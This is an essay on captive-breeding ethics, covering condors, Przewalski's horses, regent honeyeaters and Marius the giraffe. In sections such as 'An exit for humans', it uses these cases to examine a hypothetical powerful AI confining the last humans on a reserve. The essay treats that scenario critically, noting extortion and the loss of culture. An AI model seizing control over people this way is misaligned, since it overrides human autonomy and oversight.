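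The zoologist Carl Koford began the first long study of California condors in the late 1930s. About 45 per cent of the condors he saw at five sites were immature. Since the population seemed stable, condors must have been raising plenty of young but dying too fast. Koford blamed people who disturbed nests and spoiled habitat, and he wanted larger sanctuaries. Later researchers found that condors had more than enough food and nesting sites, which suggested that something else was killing them.

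By 1982 only 22 wild condors were left. Biologists studying them closely found that a pair that loses an egg will often lay a second and even a third. They could therefore take eggs for zoos to hatch and still leave the pair a chance of raising a chick. They planned to keep some breeding pairs in the wild and add zoo-bred birds to the flock. Then, in the winter of 1984–85, six adults, 40 per cent of the wild flock, died or disappeared, leaving only one breeding pair. Searchers found just one of the six bodies, and that bird had died of lead poisoning.

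In December 1985 the US Fish and Wildlife Service announced that it would capture the last six wild condors. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Hopes to Seize All 6 Free Condors*, the National Audubon Society wanted the agency to keep to its original plan of leaving three free. The society had supported captive breeding since 1977, but it feared that nobody would protect the condor's habitat once it held no condors, as the Los Angeles Times' *California's Last Condor in Wild Captured* reports. The society sued, and a judge halted the captures until an appeals court reversed the order in 1986. While the case was before the courts, a female known as AC-3, who had produced five hatchlings, died on an operating table. Sports Illustrated's *Last Chance for the Condor* (1987) reports that someone had shot her with a shotgun and that a bullet she had swallowed with her food had paralysed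 her gut.

On 19 April 1987 trappers fired a net over AC-9, a seven-year-old male and the last wild California condor. He became the 27th in captivity, 13 of which had come to the zoos as wild-laid eggs. The species had not yet bred in a zoo. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Last Wild California Condor Captured for Breeding Program* (1987) quotes William Horn, an assistant secretary of the interior: "We plan to return what we have temporarily taken from nature". He said the agency would release birds when it understood the threats better and the zoos were producing young.

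### Puppets and releases

The condors bred well. Keepers removed eggs so that pairs would lay more, which produced more chicks than the parents could raise. People reared many of the rest by hand, hiding behind puppets that looked like adult condors, because a bird that linked humans with food would probably not live long in the wild. Nobody knows how well the puppets fooled the chicks. To teach young birds to fear people, a group of biologists would rush at a bird and turn it upside down when someone came into view. Mock power poles gave a slight shock to any bird that landed on them.

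Managers released the first two California condors in the Los Padres National Forest in January 1992. Some of the early birds sought out people even though they had been reared with puppets. One walked into the office of an inn at Big Sur and another begged from campers, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Becoming a Full Fledged Condor*. Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Researchers* reported that Vicky Meretsky, an ecologist, wanted most of the 46 condors then in the wild brought back into captivity. Managers continued the releases and also freed some of the birds they had caught in the 1980s. These birds were valuable as teachers because older condors show younger ones where to feed and how to behave, according to Time's *Helping Condors Relearn Their Wild Ways*. One of them, AC-9, returned to the wild in May 2002 after fifteen years in captivity.

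The first wild-hatched chick to survive came in 2004, and by 2008 more condors lived in the wild than in captivity, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *California Condor Recovery*. The counts below come from Alagona and from the Service's *California Condor Recovery Program 2025 Annual Population Status* (2026).

| Date | Wild | Captive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1987 | 0 | 27 | 27 |
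| Start of 1992 | 0 | 52 | 52 |
| March 2003 | 78 | 118 | 196 |
| End of 2010 | 181 | 189 | 370 |
| End of 2025 | 392 | 215 | 607 |

A later count in 2026, published by the local news site BenitoLink, found 381 condors in the wild and 215 in captivity. That year a pair nested in northern California for the first time in over a century, but the nest failed. Graham (2026) reports in *In the 1980s, California condors went extinct in the wild* that seven more captive-raised birds were released near the Oregon border in October.

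### Brower and the case for leaving condors alone

The best-known opponent of capture was David Brower, founder of the environmental group Friends of the Earth. He said that condors were "only 5% bones and blood and feathers" and that the rest was habitat. He compared condors in zoos to "feathered pigs". Koford gave a more careful version of this idea, which Friends of the Earth (1982) circulated to the press. He wrote that a condor's behaviour comes partly from a "long cultural heritage" that each bird learns from its elders over several years, so a cage-raised bird could only be a partial copy of a wild one. Brower gave the example of a tree on the Tejon Ranch where condors had roosted for 35 years, which he attributed to tradition.

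People often remember Brower's side as preferring extinction. A 2006 High Country News review of a book about the condor says Brower would rather have seen the species go extinct than be bred in captivity. William Conway, a zoo director on the expert committee that considered the question, told Braverman that a large group of critics held the view "Better dead than bred!" An eloquent plea to let the condor die out came from the California birder Rich Stallcup, not Brower. In a 1981 essay that Heneman reprints in *The condor recovery debate, 30 years later*, Stallcup addressed the condors, apologised for what humans had done to them and invited them to "die with the dignity that has always been yours".

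Friends of the Earth argued that extinction was avoidable. In its 1982 papers, it estimated that more than 30 condors remained in the wild, including at least four courting pairs and nine juveniles. It set out 24 steps for protecting them, such as buying land, keeping guns out of condor country and studying the effects of poisons. It also had good reasons to distrust the biologists. A chick had died in 1980 while researchers were measuring it, and four of eleven captive-bred Andean condors released in 1981 were already dead.

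Most of the breeding adults were gone within about three years, which undermined the group's forecast. Buying land would probably not have saved them, because condors already had habitat they were not using and can fly 150 miles in a day, well beyond any sanctuary. Poisoning was the leading cause of death that researchers identified between 1982 and 1986, although it accounted for only four of sixteen deaths. We can't know what would have happened without the captures, but a flock that had lost 40 per cent of its members in one winter was very likely to disappear, and the case for capturing the last birds was much stronger in 1985 than in 1982.

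The critics were right about the danger of returning birds to a hostile environment. A. Starker Leopold, a biologist on their side, had warned that raising condors in pens and releasing them would achieve nothing until someone corrected the causes of their decline. He wrongly blamed failed reproduction, but lead still kills condors, which swallow bullet fragments in the carcasses and gut piles that hunters leave behind. Between 1992 and 2025, lead killed at least 161 free-flying condors, half of those whose cause of death is known. Twenty-two wild condors died in 2025 and only 16 chicks fledged, while managers released 46 birds from captivity.

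Without the releases, the California flocks would shrink by 2.9 per cent a year and halve in roughly 24 years, according to *Behavioral shifts mask the success of legislation and outreach* by Bakker, Doak and colleagues (2026). The study also found that lead poisoning had become more common, although California restricted lead ammunition in the condor's range in 2008 and banned it for all hunting in 2019. One reason is that the birds have become wilder and find more of their own food, some of which contains lead. Between 1996 and 2023, the rate at which they fed on the clean carcasses that managers put out fell by 52 per cent in the central flock and 85 per cent in the southern one. The average bird in the central flock now eats about nine contaminated meals a year, up from about four before 2008. Another reason is that people are shooting more wild pigs. Some hunters may not know that the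 ban applies, as a biologist with the Yurok Tribe suggests in National Geographic's *California's endangered condors have a surprising new foe* (2026). After allowing for both changes, Bakker and colleagues found that the bans had reduced the lead in condors' blood.

Free condors therefore still live under close management. They wear numbered tags, and most carry transmitters. Biologists try to locate each bird almost daily and to trap it once or twice a year for blood tests and vaccination. Zoos treat birds with high lead levels, but *Effectiveness of Action to Reduce Exposure of Free-Ranging California Condors* (Green, Hunt and colleagues, 2008) reported that several Arizona condors died of lead poisoning despite treatment. After bird flu killed 21 condors in Arizona in 2023, the programme's partners planned to keep vaccinating wild and captive birds, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife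 Service's *Final California condor HPAI Incident Command report* (2024). Heneman asks whether this management amounts to "a very large, free-range condor zoo".

The flock in Baja California, Mexico, is good evidence that captivity did not make condors permanently dependent. Its birds also come from zoo stock and managers handle them, but the birds encounter very little lead, and the flock would grow by 1.7 per cent a year without further releases. The Californian birds seem to need help mainly because people leave lead in their food. They also decide where to fly, whom to mate with and where to nest, so they have most of the everyday autonomy that Gruen values in animals and that a zoo condor lacks.

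Brower's claim that a condor is mostly habitat is a better argument for release than for extinction. If a zoo condor has lost most of what makes it a condor, a released one can recover much of it, and the wilder feeding habits suggest that many have. Extinction would have ended the traditions along with the birds. Brower seems to have seen this too. Within weeks of AC-9's capture, he wrote that the challenge was now to make sure captive condors went free and their habitat was safe.

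Few of the last wild condors were likely to have the "death with dignity" that Stallcup imagined, growing old soaring over the mountains. AC-3, for example, died with a paralysed gut and shotgun pellets in her body.

### Whether the programme sacrifices condors for the Condor

Jamieson objects to such rescues out of concern for the individual animals. In *Against Zoos* he asks whether it is really better to confine "a few hapless Mountain Gorillas" than to let the species become extinct. He suggests that sacrificing the interests of individual gorillas to save their species treats them as "mere vehicles for their genes". Only the individual animals can be lonely or bored. The philosopher Tom Regan likewise attributes rights to individual animals, not to species.

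The objection is weaker than one might expect for the condors that biologists caught in the 1980s. AC-9 spent fifteen years in captivity, and an older male, AC-5, was taken from hills he had probably roamed for decades. But condors in their flock were dying very fast, and the agency thought captive condors might live for 50 years or more, so capture may well have saved both birds' lives as well as their species.

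The objection applies better to the condors that have never left captivity. These include 54 breeding pairs, birds on exhibit and others that managers consider unfit for release. The breeding birds are kept in aviaries so that other condors can live in the wild. A zoo could reply that the breeders are safe and have mates. Cochrane would accept this as a sufficient answer for an animal without life plans, provided the birds are content.

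Releasing a condor can also sacrifice it for the species. Since 1992, 569 free-flying condors have died, many of them from lead poisoning, and a released bird would probably have lived longer in its aviary. Managers release condors because they want a wild population, and they cannot ask a bird whether freedom is worth the risk. Anyone who agrees with Jamieson that liberty matters greatly to an animal can defend the release for the bird's own sake, which is harder for someone who thinks only welfare matters.

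### Birds that would not otherwise exist

Jamieson also asks whether living "in artificial environments of our design" is really better for such animals than never being born. The question leads to a puzzle that the philosopher Derek Parfit named the non-identity problem in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. Which individual comes into existence depends on which egg and sperm meet. Zoo managers choose a condor's parents and bring them together, so without the programme that particular chick would never have lived. The argument then runs:

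1. Without the programme, this chick would not exist.
2. An act wrongs an individual only if it leaves that individual worse off than it would otherwise have been.
3. The chick's life, though confined, is worth living, so the programme has not left it worse off.
4. Therefore the programme does not wrong the chick.

The argument doesn't cover AC-9, who already existed and whom captivity could harm in the ordinary way, or the thirteen birds that people took from the wild as eggs. It may cover some of their wild siblings. If a pair laid a second egg only because biologists had removed the first, the chick from the second egg existed because of the removal.

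One can reject the third step for some animals. Jamieson describes zoo chimpanzees that died within months of arrival, and breeding more chimpanzees for such a life would have been hard to defend. The step seems reasonable for condors, though nobody can measure the point at which a condor's life becomes worth living.

The second step is more doubtful. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child because a rich man has paid them to produce a slave. The child would not otherwise have existed and may be glad to be alive, yet most people think the couple and the owner have wronged it. If so, people can wrong someone without making them worse off, by creating them for a purpose that violates their rights. Whether this applies to condors depends on whether they have a right to liberty, which was the issue in Happy's case.

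Even if every step of the argument is sound, its conclusion applies only to the decision to breed. Once a chick has hatched, its keepers can make that same bird better or worse off by choosing whether to rear it with a puppet or with its parents, give it a small cage or a large one, and keep it or release it. They can't justify any of those choices by pointing out that the bird owes them its existence.

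The puzzle also creates a difficulty for conservationists. If being born in a zoo doesn't wrong a chick that would otherwise not exist, then extinction doesn't wrong the chicks that are never born. The programme therefore needs another justification, such as the value of the species or what people would lose if it died out. Christoph Schwitzer, a primate specialist at Bristol Zoo, told Braverman that every species has inherent value, and also that he did not want his children to grow up without blue-eyed black lemurs. The second reason is understandable, but it is a human interest, and Jamieson can still ask why the lemurs should bear the burden of serving it.

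### Captivity as a temporary measure

Many conservationists accept that confinement does harm and reply that it should be temporary. Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, governments should use ex situ conservation, which takes place outside a species' natural habitat, mainly to complement conservation in the wild. The philosopher Robert Loftin thought captive breeding was justified where the only alternative was extinction in the wild, but admitted that it was hard to know when that was the case. Chris Draper of the Born Free Foundation, an animal-welfare charity generally critical of zoos, told Braverman that he could accept taking the last members of a species into captivity if the aim was "getting them the hell out of there as quickly as possible".

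Under IUCN's guidelines on ex situ management, planners should review the threats to the species, define the captive population's purpose, and work out how large it must be and how long it must last. They should then assess the cost, the risks and the chance of success before deciding openly whether to proceed. The condor programme came nearly three decades earlier, but it would have met some of these requirements because it had a stated purpose and managers had tried less drastic measures. It would have done badly on the review of threats, because the agency took the birds in before it fully understood what was killing them.

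The record of reintroductions is fairly poor. In 1994 the zoo biologist Benjamin Beck and colleagues looked at 145 projects that had released captive-born animals and judged 16 of them, or 11 per cent, successful. A project counted as a success if it had a wild population of at least 500 living without human support, or if an analysis predicted that the population would sustain itself. In 2000 the ecologists Joern Fischer and David Lindenmayer reviewed 116 published reintroductions, including many that used wild-caught animals. They classed 26 per cent as successes, 27 per cent as failures and the rest as uncertain. Some of the uncertain projects may have succeeded since, so the eventual success rate may be higher, but the figures show that returning a species to the wild is much harder than promising to do so. The condor programme, among the most famous successes in conservation, would still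 fall short of Beck's standard.

In 2013 IUCN listed 32 species as Extinct in the Wild. Braverman asked her interviewees what people should do about a species that has no habitat left to return to. The zoo experts all said to save the species first, because nobody knows what will happen later. Loftin had argued similarly that even a caged population keeps "some future alternatives open". Habitat might recover, or public attitudes might change. Draper disagreed. He said that if the polar ice cap disappeared, keeping the remaining polar bears in zoos would be little more than "a costly diversion", since under current management they would die out in captivity anyway.

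Loftin's argument is persuasive if captivity lasts a few decades. Waiting too long to act can also be disastrous. IUCN's Mark Stanley-Price blamed delay for dooming the northern white rhino, after the people responsible failed to agree on what to do about poaching in Kenya. But conditions could always change, so Loftin's reasoning would also justify keeping a species in cages forever. Meanwhile, as the biologist Robert Lacy points out, a closed population steadily loses genetic diversity. If captivity is to be temporary, the keepers need to say what conditions would end it and what they will do if those conditions are never met.

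People may still manage animals after releasing them. Michael Hutchins of the American Zoo and Aquarium Association, writing in *Wildlife Conservation, Zoos and Animal Protection*, edited by Rowan, called fenced reserves "mega-zoos" because people must control the numbers of large animals inside them. He was defending zoos, arguing that if the wild also needs managers, it differs less from captivity than critics suppose. That is true, but even if people test the blood of both birds, a condor that can fly to Oregon still has far more liberty than one in an aviary.

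### An exit for humans

An AI that moved the last humans to a reserve could defend itself much as the Fish and Wildlife Service did, by arguing that the population was collapsing, nothing else had worked, and the confinement would last only as long as the danger. Without the prospect of release, this defence would justify bringing people in, but not holding them or their grandchildren after they could live safely outside. Most humans have life plans that confinement would obstruct, so the AI would have more reason to release them quickly than the biologists had with the condors.

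To his credit, Horn named the conditions for releasing the condors in advance, but his own agency decided when it had met them. People on a reserve would have good reason to want someone other than their keeper to decide, or at least to be able to dispute the decision. They would also want to know who was working to remove the danger that had made the reserve necessary. Zoos could not stop hunters from using lead ammunition, but a very powerful AI might remove most threats to human survival. A reserve would look more like extortion than rescue if the AI were offering people protection from a danger that it posed itself.

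Captives also need somewhere to live after release, and they need to know how to live there. Audubon wanted to leave a few condors in the wild to keep developers off the land and to teach the birds that came later. The society lost, and the agency had to buy land and train young condors with puppets and electric shocks. A keeper that meant to release humans could leave some communities outside the reserve, or at least preserve the land and let people practise governing themselves.

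Unlike AC-9, humans could decide whether freedom was worth the risk. Some might stay where it was safe, while others might prefer a shorter life outside. Stallcup's plea would make more sense for those who wanted to leave than it did for condors, although they could not fairly choose extinction for neighbours who wanted to live. The keeper might tell people born on the reserve that they would never have existed without it. That could well be true, but it would not justify confining them.

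## Przewalski's horse: what captive breeding changes

The first zoo-bred condors to be released had wild-born parents. Przewalski's horse, a stocky horse of the Central Asian steppe, spent much longer in captivity, and some living horses are nearly twenty generations removed from their wild-caught ancestors. A population can change a good deal over that many generations, both in its genes and in what its members know how to do.

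### How zoos lost and kept the horse

The Russian zoologist Ivan Polyakov described the species in 1881 from a hide and skull that hunters had given to the explorer Nikolai Przhevalsky. Zoos soon wanted live horses, and by the 1930s collectors had sent 34 foals to the West. *An Update on Status and Conservation of the Przewalski's Horse* (Turghan, Jiang and Niu, 2022) lists this demand among the important causes of the horse's extinction in the wild. Hunting, competition with livestock and several harsh winters also contributed. The last confirmed sighting was in the Mongolian part of the Gobi in 1969. The zoos that saved the species had therefore helped to eliminate it from the wild, which makes their claim to have rescued it weaker than the condor programme's.

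The captive horses nearly died out too. The herd at Askania-Nova in Ukraine died during the Second World War, and by 1945 only 31 horses remained, nine of them able to breed. In 1959 Prague Zoo held the first international meeting on saving the species, and the meeting launched a studbook recording every horse's ancestry.

All of today's Przewalski's horses descend from just 12 founders caught between 1898 and 1947, along with a few domestic horses. Novak, Ryder and colleagues (2025) explain in *Endangered Przewalski's Horse, Equus przewalskii, Cloned from Historically Cryopreserved Cells* that zoos acquired the founders for display and bred them for decades as separate lines, two of which included crosses with domestic horses. Even after the rescue began, some managers wanted to keep the lines "pure" and breed out the domestic ancestry, a policy that did not end completely until 2004. The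 policy did a lot of damage. A stallion called Kuporovitch, born in 1975, had some domestic ancestry but also carried scarce genes from two of the 12 founders. Managers bred him in only four of his 21 possible seasons, and only 61 of the 8,316 horses born between 1978 and 2023 descend from him.

In 2018 a genetic study disputed whether Przewalski's horses had ever been wild. Charleen Gaunitz and colleagues sequenced 42 ancient horse genomes, 20 of them from Botai, a settlement in Kazakhstan where people seem to have herded horses about 5,500 years ago. Przewalski's horses fell within the Botai horses' branch of the family tree. The team concluded that Przewalski's horses were feral, meaning their ancestors had escaped from herders. Modern domestic horses come almost entirely from a different stock.

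This conclusion depends on the Botai horses having been domestic. In 2021 the archaeologist William Taylor and the palaeontologist Christina Barrón-Ortiz argued that the people of Botai had hunted wild horses, and that the tooth wear others had attributed to bits also occurs in horses that were never ridden. If so, the Botai horses and Przewalski's horses could both come from one wild population. Archaeologists who worked on Botai rejected the argument, and the dispute continues. If Gaunitz and colleagues are right, the managers who neglected Kuporovitch were protecting a purity that the species never had. Their finding would also be encouraging, because it would mean that the descendants of a kept population returned to living without people and survived that way for thousands of years.

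Zoos began returning horses to China in 1985 and to Mongolia in 1992. The horses usually lived in large enclosures near the release site before being freed. At Hustai National Park in Mongolia, the first harem, a stallion with his mares and foals, left its enclosure in 1997. Mongolia now has more than 900 free horses, and the IUCN reclassified the species as Endangered in 2011. The Chinese herds are less independent. Turghan and colleagues report that managers still fed them in winter, and that China therefore continued to list the horse as Extinct in the Wild.

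Kazakhstan has only just begun reintroducing the horses. In May 2026 conservationists released a stallion from Prague and four mares from a Hungarian national park, without giving them extra feed. Albert Salemgareyev, who runs the reintroduction centre, said that the horses "make small scouting trips, but they keep coming back" (Zhalmaganbetova, *Kazakhstan's Returning Wild Horses Face First Winter as Specialists Track Their Adaptation*, 2026). After six months this is weak evidence of dependence, since any herd in unfamiliar country might stay close to places it knows. In August a mare from a Berlin zoo gave birth at the centre to the first foal in central Kazakhstan for 200 years (Discover Wildlife, *Something I will remember for the rest of my life*, 2026). One of the country's first two foals is named Botai.

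### How a small population loses variation

A dozen unrelated founders carry most of the genetic variation of the population they come from, though they miss many rare genes. Later generations lose more of this variation, much of it by chance, and small populations lose it faster.

Geneticists often measure variation by expected heterozygosity, *H*, the probability that two copies of a gene drawn at random from a population differ. Each animal carries two copies of most genes and passes one of them, at random, to each of its young. If *Ne* animals breed at random, they carry 2*Ne* copies between them. Two copies drawn from the next generation therefore have a probability of 1/(2*Ne*) of coming from the very same parental copy, in which case they are identical. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as before. Each generation thus multiplies *H* by 1 − 1/(2*Ne*), and after *t* generations:

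H(t)/H(0) = (1 − 1/(2Ne))^t

H(0) is the variation at the start, H(t) is the variation after *t* generations, and *Ne* is the effective population size. That is the size of an idealised population, with every animal equally likely to breed, that would lose variation as fast as the real one. The effective size is usually well below the headcount. A herd of 10 stallions and 90 mares has an effective size of 36, because half of the next generation's genes come from the ten stallions. The formula leaves out mutation, natural selection and newcomers from other populations.

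With an effective size of 50, a population loses 1 per cent of its remaining variation in each generation. That sounds harmless, but it adds up:

| Generations | Variation left, *Ne* = 50 | Variation left, *Ne* = 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 97% |
| 20 | 82% | 95% |
| 40 | 67% | 90% |

In 1986 the biologist Michael Soulé and colleagues proposed that breeding programmes should try to keep 90 per cent of a species' original variation for 200 years. Many programmes have since settled for 100 years. The 90 per cent figure is a practical compromise, not a biological threshold. The effective population size needed to reach it depends on the length of a generation. If a generation takes ten years, a century is ten generations and an effective size of 50 is just enough. If a generation takes two and a half years, a century is 40 generations and the programme needs an effective size of about 190.

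The studbook can be used to estimate how much genetic variation the horses have kept. The kinship of two animals is the probability that two copies of a gene, one drawn from each animal, descend from the same ancestral copy. The average kinship across a population equals the share of the original variation that it has lost. Novak and colleagues give an average of about 0.22 for 121 horses in North America and 0.17 for 1,161 reintroduced horses, so these populations have kept roughly 78 and 83 per cent. Both figures are below the usual target and close to the 82 per cent that the formula gives for an effective size of 50 after 20 generations, although the horses' real effective size must have varied greatly.

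Lost variation matters partly because relatives tend to carry the same harmful genes, and a foal that inherits one from both parents may suffer. Turghan and colleagues link inbreeding in captive Przewalski's horses to high mortality, reproductive abnormalities and shorter lives. Inbred populations may also cope badly with new diseases. *Major Histocompatibility Complex (MHC) Diversity of the Reintroduction Populations* (2022) reports little variation in one of the horses' immune genes and cites an inbreeding coefficient of 0.19. For comparison, the coefficient is 0.25 for the foal of a full brother and sister and 0.125 for the foal of half-siblings.

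Jamieson cites a 1979 study by Katherine Ralls and colleagues in which inbred young of some zoo species died six or seven times as often as young that were not inbred. Many curators had not noticed this because they kept poor breeding records. Most programmes now give priority to animals with few relatives in the population, so managers have to decide which animals' young the population needs.

Cloning can recover some of the lost variation, but only from animals whose cells were frozen. San Diego Zoo froze cells from Kuporovitch in 1980, and Novak and colleagues used them to make 11 cloned embryos, which they implanted in domestic mares. Two foals were born, Kurt in 2020 and Ollie in 2023. Kuporovitch was less than half as closely related to the North American horses as they were, on average, to each other, so foals by his clones would bring back genes that managers had nearly bred out.

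### Adaptation to captivity

Captivity also changes which animals have the most offspring. A nervous animal may breed badly or injure itself in an enclosure, while one that tolerates people, crowds and a feeding routine does well. The calmer animal's genes then spread, even if no keeper intends it. Wariness of predators may fade too, because in a zoo it has drawbacks and no benefit.

The best-known measurement of this effect comes from steelhead trout in Oregon's Hood River, where a hatchery raises young fish and releases them to swim to the sea. Hitoshi Araki, Becky Cooper and Michael Blouin used DNA from returning adults to reconstruct a three-generation family tree. In *Genetic Effects of Captive Breeding Cause a Rapid, Cumulative Fitness Decline in the Wild* (2007), they compared hatchery fish that had two wild parents with hatchery fish that had one wild and one hatchery-raised parent.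 All these fish grew up in the same hatchery, so their own upbringing could not explain a difference. The fish with a hatchery-raised parent left fewer offspring in the river. The team estimated that each generation of captive rearing cut reproductive success in the wild by about 40 per cent.

Later work mostly supports a genetic effect, though its size varies. In 2009 the same team reported that river-born fish with two hatchery-raised parents had 37 per cent of the reproductive success of fish with two wild parents. In 2012 Mark Christie and colleagues found that the parents that produced the most young in the hatchery had offspring that did worst in the wild, as one would expect if the hatchery selected for fish suited to hatchery life. A 2014 review by Christie, Michael Ford and Blouin covered six studies of four salmon species and found that early-generation hatchery fish had, on average,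 about half the reproductive success of wild fish, though this figure reflects upbringing as well as genes. By contrast, Maureen Hess and colleagues found little or no loss of reproductive success in a population of Chinook salmon in Idaho whose hatchery used only wild fish as parents.

Horses probably adapt to captivity more slowly than steelhead trout, because a mare has at most one foal a year. A female steelhead lays thousands of eggs, nearly all of which would die in a river. A hatchery saves most of them, which gives selection a very large number of fish to act on.

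The geneticist Richard Frankham reviewed evidence from many species in *Genetic Adaptation to Captivity in Species Conservation Programs* (2008). He concluded that genetic adaptations to captivity are overwhelmingly harmful when a population returns to the wild, and that they grow with the number of generations in captivity. Some of the clearest evidence came from an experiment he helped to run, in which 23 fruit fly populations spent 50 generations in comfortable laboratory conditions before researchers moved them to harsher ones that stood in for the wild. Their reproductive success there was 64 to 86 per cent below that of control flies. The smallest populations did badly because of inbreeding, and the largest because they had adapted best to the laboratory.

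A large captive population preserves more genetic variation but also adapts to captivity faster, which is a problem for zoos. Frankham recommended keeping several smaller populations apart and crossing them before release. He thought that breeding fewer generations in captivity would help more but was impractical for most animals.

Turghan and colleagues mention a suggestion that adaptation to captivity poses no threat to Przewalski's horses because they have already spent 16 generations there, but this is a poor argument, since the flies got worse over 50 generations. The herds at Hustai are better evidence, because they feed themselves all year and raise foals in a country with wolves. Whatever captivity did to them, they can still live as wild horses, though nobody can say whether they do it as well as their ancestors did.

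### The regent honeyeater's song

Animals can also lose behaviour that is partly learned. The regent honeyeater is a songbird of south-eastern Australia, and *Conserving avian vocal culture* (2025) estimates that fewer than 250 adults may remain. Young males learn to sing by imitating older males, but they cannot learn from their fathers, who stop singing while the young are in the territory. Breeding groups are often more than 100 kilometres apart, so many young males probably fail to find another male to copy in time.

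Crates and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of vocal culture and fitness costs in a critically endangered songbird*, compared historical recordings with the songs of the remaining wild males and tracked which males bred. They found that 27 per cent did not sing the normal song of their region, and 12 per cent sang only the songs of other species. Males with unusual songs were less likely to find a mate or to nest. Isolation may explain part of this, since a male with no other males to copy may also have few females nearby. The songs had also become simpler over the decades. In the Blue Mountains, where most of the birds live, some males sing a version of the local song with half the syllables, according to *Frequency-dependence may moderate fitness costs linked to reduced bird song complexity* (2024). As its title suggests, a simple song may do a male less harm once many of his rivals sing it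 too.

Zoo-bred honeyeaters sing a different song from wild ones. Keepers started the zoo population with nestlings taken from the wild in 1995. They have since raised young males together in a crèche, away from adults, so that the adults would breed more. With no adults to learn from, the young males learned from each other, and as adults they still warbled like juveniles. Zoos released 285 birds in Victoria between 2001 and 2020. A male with the crèche song would probably have had trouble attracting a wild female, and zoo-bred females prefer the crèche song to the wild one.

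*Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* (2026) describes three years of trials in which researchers tried to teach zoo-bred male honeyeaters a wild song before release. The trials used six groups, which differed mainly in the teaching method and the number of pupils. *Animal culture* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that efforts to retrain captive honeyeaters have had some success. However, a released male that sings the right song may still fail to breed. Keepers also have to choose which version of a culture to restore, and here they chose the most common song in the release area.

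Recordings can sometimes replace a living teacher. Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian magazine *TechInsider*, describes how Argentine physicists synthesised a song that local birds had sung in a city park in the 1960s and later lost. Within three months of the song's return, one bird was repeating it. A single bird doesn't restore a tradition, but the result suggests that a well-recorded song can be recovered.

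Some birds can recover a lost song over several generations without hearing the original. In 2009 Olga Fehér and colleagues reported on zebra finches that had grown up alone and sang abnormally. Young males that learned from these birds changed the song a little, and after three or four generations of pupils it was close to the wild song. The zoo honeyeaters probably could not recover their song this way, because each year's males learned from others of their own age, so improvements could not build up.

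### What survives with the genes

Jamieson asked whether captive "Mongolian Wild Horses" were still wild horses "in any but the thinnest biological sense". He was thinking of genetics, since inbred captives may have different traits from wild animals, but the question also applies to behaviour. Turghan and colleagues note that nobody studied the species in the wild before it disappeared there, which makes the question hard to answer. Biologists still disagree about whether the Gobi was its natural home or only its last refuge.

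Captive breeding may not explain why reintroduced horses eat differently from the last wild ones. In 2017 Petra Kaczensky and colleagues analysed old tail hair and found that wild horses had eaten many shrubs in winter, whereas reintroduced horses eat grass all year. The researchers thought it more likely that people and livestock had kept the wild horses away from the best pasture than that captivity had wiped out a tradition of eating shrubs. If they are right, the reintroduced horses eat better than the last wild ones did.

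Released Przewalski's horses have formed harems and bachelor groups much like those of feral domestic horses. They seem to need only their inherited tendencies, enough space and other horses. Kurt, the clone, inherited these tendencies but lacked a herd. As a foal he fiercely protected the domestic mare who bore him, which The Chronicle of the Horse (2025) describes as wild stallion behaviour. But he didn't know how Przewalski's horses interact with one another, according to San Diego Zoo Wildlife Alliance's *World's First Successfully Cloned Endangered Przewalski's Horse* (2022). The zoo paired him with Holly, a filly who had grown up in a herd, so that he could learn from her.

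Genes therefore preserve the capacity for a way of life, but not necessarily the way of life itself. A stallion will defend mares if he has any. A honeyeater will sing, but it must hear the song of the Blue Mountains to learn it. If a species is simply a line of descent, the honeyeater would survive even if every male warbled like a chick. That survival would be well worth having, since an extinct species cannot relearn anything, but it would be a smaller success than one would infer from the population figures. Koford worried that a cage-raised condor would be only a partial copy of a wild one, and that description would fit these honeyeaters well.

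### Languages, skills and institutions

Humans learn far more of their way of life than horses or honeyeaters do, and culture can vanish much faster than genes. Suppose that a keeper held a closed human population with an effective size of 50 and let people choose their own partners. With generations of 25 years, the population would keep 96 per cent of its genetic variation over a century and 67 per cent over a thousand years. Immigrant families, by comparison, often lose their language in three generations. A keeper could therefore meet every genetic target that zoos have set while the population lost the language, crafts and religion of its first members.

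Skills can disappear within one working life if people stop using them. In the 2000s the American agency that maintains nuclear warheads found it could no longer make a material called Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, and almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. The agency recovered the process with a large scientific staff and at considerable expense. People whose keeper supplied all their medicine and machinery would have little reason to practise making either, and far fewer resources for relearning how.

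Institutions may be even harder to store. A library can keep the text of a constitution, but people learn to accept a lost election or a judge's ruling mostly by living among people who already do.

Humans are also good at rebuilding culture. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s and 1980s, the pupils, who shared no language, created one. Younger children then made its grammar richer, rather as the zebra finches improved their teachers' song. So a kept population would be very unlikely to end up without language or some kind of customs and rules. But it could permanently lose particular languages and customs, along with knowledge that took centuries to accumulate.

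Free people also abandon languages and crafts, often gladly, but they usually do so while taking up something else they want or need, and they can still live without a keeper afterwards. Captives who had forgotten how to farm or govern would be unable to live without their keeper, even if they were free to leave. The keeper could cause this without intending to, as zoos did when they ruined the honeyeater's song.

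People born on a reserve might not complain. Zoo-bred female honeyeaters prefer the crèche song because they grew up with it, and these people might likewise prefer the life they knew. Their contentment would be poor evidence of what their great-grandparents had lost. Unlike the birds, they could read about how their ancestors lived and ask to have some of it back, but only if the keeper had left them the books and someone had taught them to read.

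## Marius the giraffe: who decides which lives a breeding programme needs

Zoos nearly lost the scarce genes of the stallion Kuporovitch by breeding him too little. Breeding programmes more often have the opposite problem, a healthy animal that has common genes and takes up space another animal could use. Copenhagen Zoo killed one such animal, a two-year-old giraffe called Marius, on 9 February 2014.

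### The zoo's reasons

The zoo killed Marius with a bolt pistol. Staff then skinned and dissected him in front of visitors, including children, and fed him to the lions. *Danish zoo kills giraffe to prevent inbreeding* (Steed, 2014) reported that more than 20,000 people had signed a petition to save him and that a private buyer had offered 500,000 euros. Wildlife parks in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands had also offered to take him, according to National Geographic (2014).

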